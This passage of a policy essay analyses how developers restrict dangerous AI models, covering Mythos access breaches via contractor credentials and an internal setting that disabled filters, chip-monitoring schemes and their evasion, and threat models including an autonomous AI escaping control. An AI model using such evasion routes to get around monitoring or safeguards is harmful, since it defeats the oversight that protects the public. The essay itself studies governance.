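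Anthropic applied this approach unusually strictly to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill grew out of general coding ability. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found working exploits in the morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic feared that attackers would do the same. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools.

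Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to about 40 more organisations. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, but a company does gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell. The danger was still real, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack.

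On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

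One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that prevent ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive biology. Existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic may have been closer to finishing its safeguards than the June announcement implied, or it may have accepted weaker safeguards than it had said it needed.

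The filters seem to have worked fairly well. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyberattacks it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But it can report only the misuse it detects, and Fable had been public for less than three months of that period. Mowshowitz adds that AISI is much better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even AISI is near the limit of what is possible.

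Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in the filters around them, as do the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A thief who copied the weights of Fable, the public product, would therefore also have Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The company normally keeps these users' data for 30 days, but some security customers who were already exempt may remain exempt until Anthropic can run its monitoring inside customers' own systems. Until then, Anthropic has less data to examine if one of these customers misuses the model.

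### OpenAI's vetted access

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI chose a broader approach, which focuses less on restricting what models can do and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, was to grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members verify their identity, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues for objective criteria and automated checks because it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

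OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how the company's three levels of access differ. If a user asks for a demonstration attack on a publicly known flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help. The version for verified defenders writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group can use under stronger checks, will also run it.

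GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Someone who broke into a vetted OpenAI account would therefore gain little capability beyond what the public already had, whereas anyone who reached Mythos Preview got abilities that no public model had. This let OpenAI admit thousands of people at less risk. But an identity check doesn't show what a user intends, and honest users can lose control of their accounts. OpenAI requires its most trusted users to log in with methods that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords.

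The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now takes applications for access. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported.

### The launch-day intruders

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed on the first day. A handful of people in a private online forum started using the model on 7 April and were still using it when Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Kachwala, 2026). The forum, on Discord, was devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's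 naming habits, which they had learned from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

The group told Bloomberg that it was curious and had not used the model for hacking. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group's members were "building simple websites". One of them also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

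Anthropic's August risk report described the contractors mentioned earlier, who had obtained a key to its models. Published accounts of the report do not link this to the forum, but the two stories have a lot in common.

| | Press reports, April | Anthropic's risk report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A few forum members, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling companies |
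| Way in | The contractor's credentials and a guessed address | A flaw in a data-collection platform, which gave them a key |
| Where | An outside vendor's systems | An outside vendor's systems |
| Time with Mythos Preview | 7 April to at least 21 April | Roughly two weeks |
| How Anthropic found out | It was investigating "a report" on 21 April | An outside tip in April |

The breach described in the press and the one Anthropic reported are probably the same event. The accounts differ mainly on how the intruders got in, and they may describe different steps of one method. If there were two events, Anthropic would have disclosed an obscure breach of Mythos Preview in its report and left out the famous one, which would be odd given how many embarrassing failures it admits there.

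The intruders' route into Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks. While Mythos Preview was available, it ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customers' data or entered its core networks, and it considered the risk low after reviewing the logs.

Mowshowitz agrees that the intruders are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and worries more that they collected answers for distillation. They had enough time. Anthropic counts copying as a successful attack if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they measurably improve another model's dangerous skills. At 50 tokens a second, a single conversation running day and night for two weeks would produce about

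50 × 14 × 86,400 ≈ 60 million tokens

or 10,000 transcripts of 6,000 tokens each. No evidence suggests that the group did this, and people building simple websites would have needed far less.

### Contractors without filters

Anthropic's risk report also disclosed a much longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used it without the biological filters. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

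Anthropic had left its vendors to vet these people. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about, and the company admits that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. Anthropic had not considered this route in its February risk report, so in August it raised its estimate of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

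Anthropic then used another Claude model to check everything people had typed through these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a handful that could have had either good or bad purposes, but no clear misuse.

Anthropic also argues that real help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks, and that most of the conversations were short. This is less reassuring than the review, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and someone with bad intentions could have asked a little at a time. The review covered everyone's messages, but it relied on a model to flag anything suspicious. The company now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it has not found.

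### Why partners matter, and what a developer can undo

The launch-day intruders got in through another company's systems. The missing filters were Anthropic's own mistake, but it had relied on other companies to vet the people who used the unfiltered model. Each partner adds staff, contractors and passwords, and an intruder can get in through any one of them. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, so a leak "was bound to happen". The earlier formula for leaks supports this. If each of 3,000 people independently has a 0.1 percent chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

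Lindner also concludes that China must already have broken in, because a random online group did. The group's success shows that breaking in took little skill, but it is not evidence that a state did it.

If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic could never have ended its access, let alone within 90 minutes of finding out. It also could not have reread the contractors' queries, because they would not have passed through its servers. A developer that controls access can therefore recover from some failures that would be permanent after a theft, but it cannot take back answers that an intruder has saved, including any working exploits.

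### Companies that decide for everyone

Controlled access gives a few companies a great deal of power. Anthropic chose which organisations could search their software with the strongest tool available, and in April it had not published a full list of them. OpenAI's criteria are more open, but the company still sets them itself. Developers also restrict their own staff less tightly than their customers. Anthropic used its strong unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for its own work. An analyst who writes as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it kept going internally while its competitors slowed down. Mowshowitz points out that the protections Anthropic plans for automated AI research would guard against theft but not against the concentration of power.

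One reply is that governments can overrule the companies. After the June release, the US government used its export-control powers to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, first to a set of American organisations. The government could therefore control the company, but it had its own interests, and the foreign hospitals and power companies that relied on the model were not represented in it.

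Outside audits and published rules for who gets access would be a better answer, because they would limit the companies without leaving every decision to a ministry. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so by August.

Publishing the weights would spread only some of this power, because the largest uses of a model still require tens of thousands of chips, and those who own that many are mostly the same large companies and states.

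### Defenders left outside

In April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already using it. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so giving it access before CISA fits poorly with a programme for defenders. According to Tech Brew, the White House was working on a version for more agencies.

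Far more than one agency lacked access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of that number.

Anthropic's best reply is that it chose partners whose work protects other people. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and everyone who installed the update benefited without using the model. Finding flaws was also no longer the bottleneck, so thousands of extra users might only have added to the backlog of repairs. But a safer browser doesn't help a small water company with its own ageing software unless the browser was its weak point, and Lindner expects small companies to struggle most.

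The restriction also gave defenders some time. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* suggests that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 were as capable as Mythos 5 by August, but that is one commentator's opinion, and AISI's tests in July had found open-weight models still months behind. The evidence is better for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. The first partners therefore had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model, and those invited in June had about five.

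### The cost to outside research

Filters also block honest scientists, because biologists need to ask about viruses and toxins and a filter can't always detect a user's intent. Anthropic has since retrained Fable 5's biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The remaining effect on most scientific work may be small. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But these scores average over many sciences, so they are weak evidence about the effect on virology, where researchers will encounter the filters most often.

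Safety researchers can ask a closed model questions, but they can't examine its internal calculations or retrain it unless the developer gives them access. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer updates or withdraws the model. The suspension of Fable 5 would have interrupted any study that depended on that model.

Open-weight models a few months behind are good enough for many of these studies, but they are poor substitutes for the strongest models when researchers are studying behaviour that appears there first, such as recognising when a test is under way. METR's inspection of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders deep access without publishing anything, but the company still chooses the outsiders and can redact their findings.

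### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights object to anyone controlling who may use a model. Users who have downloaded a model don't need approval to run it, and no government order can switch off every copy. A hospital can use the model to check its private software without sending any of it to another company. Researchers can study the weights directly, and programmers in countries that a developer does not serve can build their own tools.

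Open models have spread widely, according to Özcan and colleagues. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, held more than 200,000 that generate text. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open projects in generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The economic benefit of open models is harder to measure, because the available estimates mostly concern open science or open-source software in general, which may not be a good guide to AI models.

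Open weights could also help defenders, most of whom will never get through a vetting programme. In Fort's test, small, cheap models could recognise a serious flaw once someone had isolated the right piece of code, and the people who maintain a program often know which pieces are risky. But attackers get the same model on the same day. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find it, repair it and get every user to install the repair.

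Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks, and to restrict access otherwise. Developers would judge each model separately rather than treat openness as always right or always wrong. But no common standard stops one company from publishing a model that another considers too dangerous, and a single release makes everyone else's caution much less useful.

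A fixed delay might be easier to agree on. Developers could release a model's weights only after defenders had had access to closed models of similar ability for some months. Moonshot's policy of not extending the frontier of hacking ability has a similar effect, and the company published Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after a closed model reached the same overall score. Two months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but many hospitals and factories take longer to install fixes. A delay offers far less protection against biological weapons, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing software.

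## Watching and limiting research so that a breakthrough is not a surprise

A developer can restrict access to a dangerous model only once it knows the model is dangerous. If the danger is a surprise, or comes from a team nobody was watching, restrictions come too late. Governments could get earlier warning by watching research as it happens, or gain time by slowing it down. Most proposals start with chips, because they are the easiest part of AI development to see.

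### Why governments look to compute

Anyone can copy an idea or a model file in secret, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all of the best AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

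The European and Californian laws described earlier use training compute to decide which developers have special duties, but neither limits how much compute a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same class because of its abilities, so the law could still cover powerful models if training becomes more efficient. California's law has no such exception to its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though it counts compute from later rounds of training as well as the first.

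A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How monitoring would work

All of these rules rely on developers to report honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments that distrust each other could check compliance.

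Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology. Alternatively, each chip could prove its own location by answering messages from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds shows that the chip is no further away than

distance = 300,000 km per second × t / 2

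A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of jobs on computers that both sides trust. The owner would also have to account for enough chip time that the unexplained remainder would be too small for a forbidden training run. One H100 at 40 percent of its maximum speed needs about 694,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the unexplained share would have to stay below 10 percent. If a cheat could spread the run over a year, the limit would fall to 0.8 percent.

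Another approach is to let chips exchange data quickly within a group of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside it. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data. But it would be hard to use the group in a large training run, because chips in such a run constantly exchange updates to the whole model.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements even at short notice if they accepted intrusive inspections. But when the two wrote, most of the technical methods still needed years of research, and some would have to withstand attacks by the state under inspection.

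### "The Closing Window"

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He describes 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training becomes much more efficient; a new kind of AI needs little compute, or models become dangerous when they run for longer; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; an AI that can survive without human help gets out |
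| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to track; many more factories make chips; developers learn to train across small, scattered sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; war or new AI powers make agreement harder |
| Possible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states are unwilling to enforce the rules |

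Efficiency gains are among the hardest advances to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a method. They also weaken any fixed limit on compute. At the rates given earlier, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today could fit under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP roughly one to four years from now.

Even if most chips stay in large data centres, a government could track 99 percent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a dangerous training run. If developers could also train one model across many small sites, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters or look for suspicious internet traffic between them.

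Recovery is hardest once a dangerous model exists. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to watch far more places. The developer could offer to delete the model, but training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that all of them are gone.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to develop another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. The METR assessment described earlier found that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Some existing models may therefore already be close to the point that Barnett wants governments to avoid.

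He first recommends tracking existing chips. New chips should work only if their location is verified, and small buyers should mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips. He also wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report their models' abilities, and start sharing information between rivals, especially the United States and China.

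Barnett considers the burden relatively small. That is fair for reporting and diplomacy, but a university that could no longer buy its own chips would depend on a few cloud companies. He argues for acting early because nobody will know where the point of no return is until after passing it. A government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any restriction at any time. It is a good argument for measures that impose little burden, such as a register of chips, but a halt to AI development needs direct evidence of danger.

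### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the leading companies without stopping them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises the five rules he wants in law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

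- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
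- Above certain levels of ability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to block internal training goes beyond what the companies had proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter deployment. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would not have let its evaluator block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The difference matters for an unexpected breakthrough because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

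Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company trained a much stronger model every six months (182 days), each new model could work on its successor for 92 percent of that time with a 14-day wait, and for about half of it with a 90-day wait. The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would slow but not stop.

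Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it did so mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions). During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which helps protect against both theft and accidents.

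Of the proposals discussed here, this one best suits the case where a large company is surprised by what its own model can do. Evaluators would have weeks before the release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview to discover skills nobody had aimed for. They could still miss an ability that nobody thought to test, and each evaluator would be one more person who could leak a secret.

The plan would do almost nothing about small groups. According to the technology site BestHub, Anthropic's June framework covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The team of six in the first section would fall below all three thresholds. Exempting small teams spares them paperwork they could not afford, but it also leaves out the people least prepared for an unexpected breakthrough.

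### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect voluntary pauses to work, because states see AI as a source of military power. They propose instead that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominating the rest. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and, at the extreme, include bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

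States would make deterrence more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. For terrorists and small hostile states, governments would instead deny access to the inputs for AI by tracking chips, stopping smuggling and protecting model weights. AI companies would also have to block malicious users, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to produce known pathogens.

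Deterrence works poorly against unexpected breakthroughs. A threat can change the plans of a government that knows it is racing for dominance, but it cannot deter a company from making a discovery it does not expect. Rivals would also have to notice the result quickly and interpret it correctly, and they would probably not notice a group working with ten rented chips.

The strategy offers more protection against theft than against an unplanned breakthrough, because securing model weights stops some thieves and a shortage of chips limits what the others can do with a stolen model. But its reliance on sabotage can conflict with preventing theft. A state's spies need to get inside a project to know when to sabotage it, and the same access could let them copy the model.

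### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also work at MIRI, and Barnett based the system of restraint in his paper on theirs. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

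| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or undermines monitoring | Restricted |

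People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But the ban on large training runs would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

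The limits on chips have gaps. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of their maximum speed perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so an unmonitored group could soon exceed the amount of computation that requires approval. It would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. With 19 such clusters, it could get there in under 100 days if combining them didn't reduce their efficiency. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 19 clusters would cost $9.5 million, which is far too much for most amateurs but affordable for a rich criminal group or a small state.

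The same cluster has enough memory to run one copy of a stolen model with a trillion weights. A thief could therefore use the model to search for software flaws without entering a monitored building, but could not run thousands of agents.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better methods would soon make the chip limits useless. If efficiency tripled each year, a cluster limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year to give the same protection, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for individual computers. A completely new method could cause the same problem suddenly.

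The three plans and existing law would cover the three routes very unevenly.

| | A large company's surprise | A small group's new method | A thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in force | Some duties to test and report, but no limit on training | Almost no coverage below the thresholds | Requires security in the EU and disclosure in California |
| Amodei's plan | Good chance of catching it, if testers look for the right ability | Exempt | Better security, but no control over a stolen copy |
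| Deterrence and denial | Only if rivals notice in time | Helps only if the method needs many chips | Makes theft harder and large-scale use harder |
| Draft treaty | Prevents most such training runs | Depends on research limits | Prevents large-scale use outside monitored sites, but not a single copy |

### Can anyone limit ideas?

Byrnes's scenario needs about 2 × 10²² FLOP on ten H100s. Such a run would require approval under the draft treaty, but the cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring, so only the limits on research could stop the run.

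Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to regulate small experiments and the papers that describe them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their own alternatives as safer or more controllable.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs use only approved methods. These measures could work reasonably well for improvements to today's models, but they would work much less well for Byrnes's method, which might come from a neuroscientist whom governments had not identified. The draft would let governments extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, but they would first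 have to recognise the danger.

Limits on compute cannot replace limits on ideas. Barnett found in an earlier study that researchers could have developed about half of 36 important innovations on eight H100s. AI agents make limits on ideas even harder to enforce, because a government can interview a human researcher but cannot easily find out what a downloaded model is working on in someone's office.

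The mildest way to limit ideas is voluntary secrecy, as when Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold the graphite measurements. It takes little effort and needs no new law, but a single researcher who refuses can defeat it, as Joliot-Curie's team showed. AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Outside safety researchers must then study systems without knowing how they work, while the companies' own staff keep using the methods.

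Publication review lets someone other than the researcher decide what to publish. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind after months of argument, and journals published both papers in 2012. The teams had finished the experiments and told colleagues about some of the results before the board became involved.

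AI would leave reviewers with far more papers to check and less time to check them. Suppose researchers write 50,000 AI papers a year and five contain a dangerous new method. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the dangerous papers and wrongly hold back 2 percent of the others, they will stop four dangerous papers and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the fifth dangerous paper will still be available to everyone.

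Reviewers would also struggle to separate safety research from research that makes AI more powerful. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them follow people's wishes. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Blocking it in 2017 would have slowed both safety work and the AI race.

Classifying research controls it from the start, but only among people who accept the rules. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, so secrecy gave Britain at most a four-year lead. A lead of a few years could be very valuable in AI, but classification would exclude many foreign scientists and leave fewer people to find mistakes. It would also move the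 work to an organisation that might want to use the result as a weapon.

All three forms of secrecy can make a breakthrough more surprising to everyone outside. A confidential place to report unexpected results would avoid part of this problem. Software researchers already warn a program's makers privately before they publish a flaw. The team of six could likewise tell a government laboratory that its model had begun doing weeks of research alone, and get help with security without publishing the method. This would work only if the team recognised what it had and trusted the government, but it would place almost no burden on ordinary researchers.

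### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will end in superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

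Unlike the other plans, resilience helps however an attacker got the capability, and nobody has to detect the breakthrough first. A hospital with working backups, for example, is better protected whether the attacker used a stolen model, a published one or a new invention. In the formula from the first section, resilience lowers the chance that others are unprepared, while most of the plans above try to stop someone from getting the capability. Resilience is also useful if AGI never arrives.

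Scher and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They expect AI to help create at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that is cheap to attack with and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in computer security, attackers could hold it for some time first.

The slow pace of organisations also protects people from economic disruption more than from attackers. A bank may need years to change how it works, but a criminal with one server has nothing to reorganise. Slow organisations also take longer to repair their systems, which makes resilience more urgent. Resilience would help least against the sudden superintelligence that Byrnes fears, which might find weaknesses nobody had considered.

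### Who benefits from the restrictions

Companies that ask for regulation may also want protection from competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Scientific American noted that an earlier warning from Anthropic came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

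The details of Amodei's plan partly answer the charge. It would burden the largest companies and exempt small ones, whereas a company seeking protection would usually want the opposite. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, while companies often ask for a weak national law that overrides them. And he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him about state laws and lawsuits, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

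Other restrictions would help established companies more. If small buyers had to rent computing power instead of buying chips, the large cloud companies would gain customers. The draft treaty could protect existing AI products most of all, even though MIRI wants to stop the companies that make them. Those companies could keep selling models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while the treaty would forbid newcomers from training rivals on the same scale. Governments could reduce this advantage by regulating prices or requiring companies to give others access to their models, but they would then have to supervise the companies' business as well as their research.
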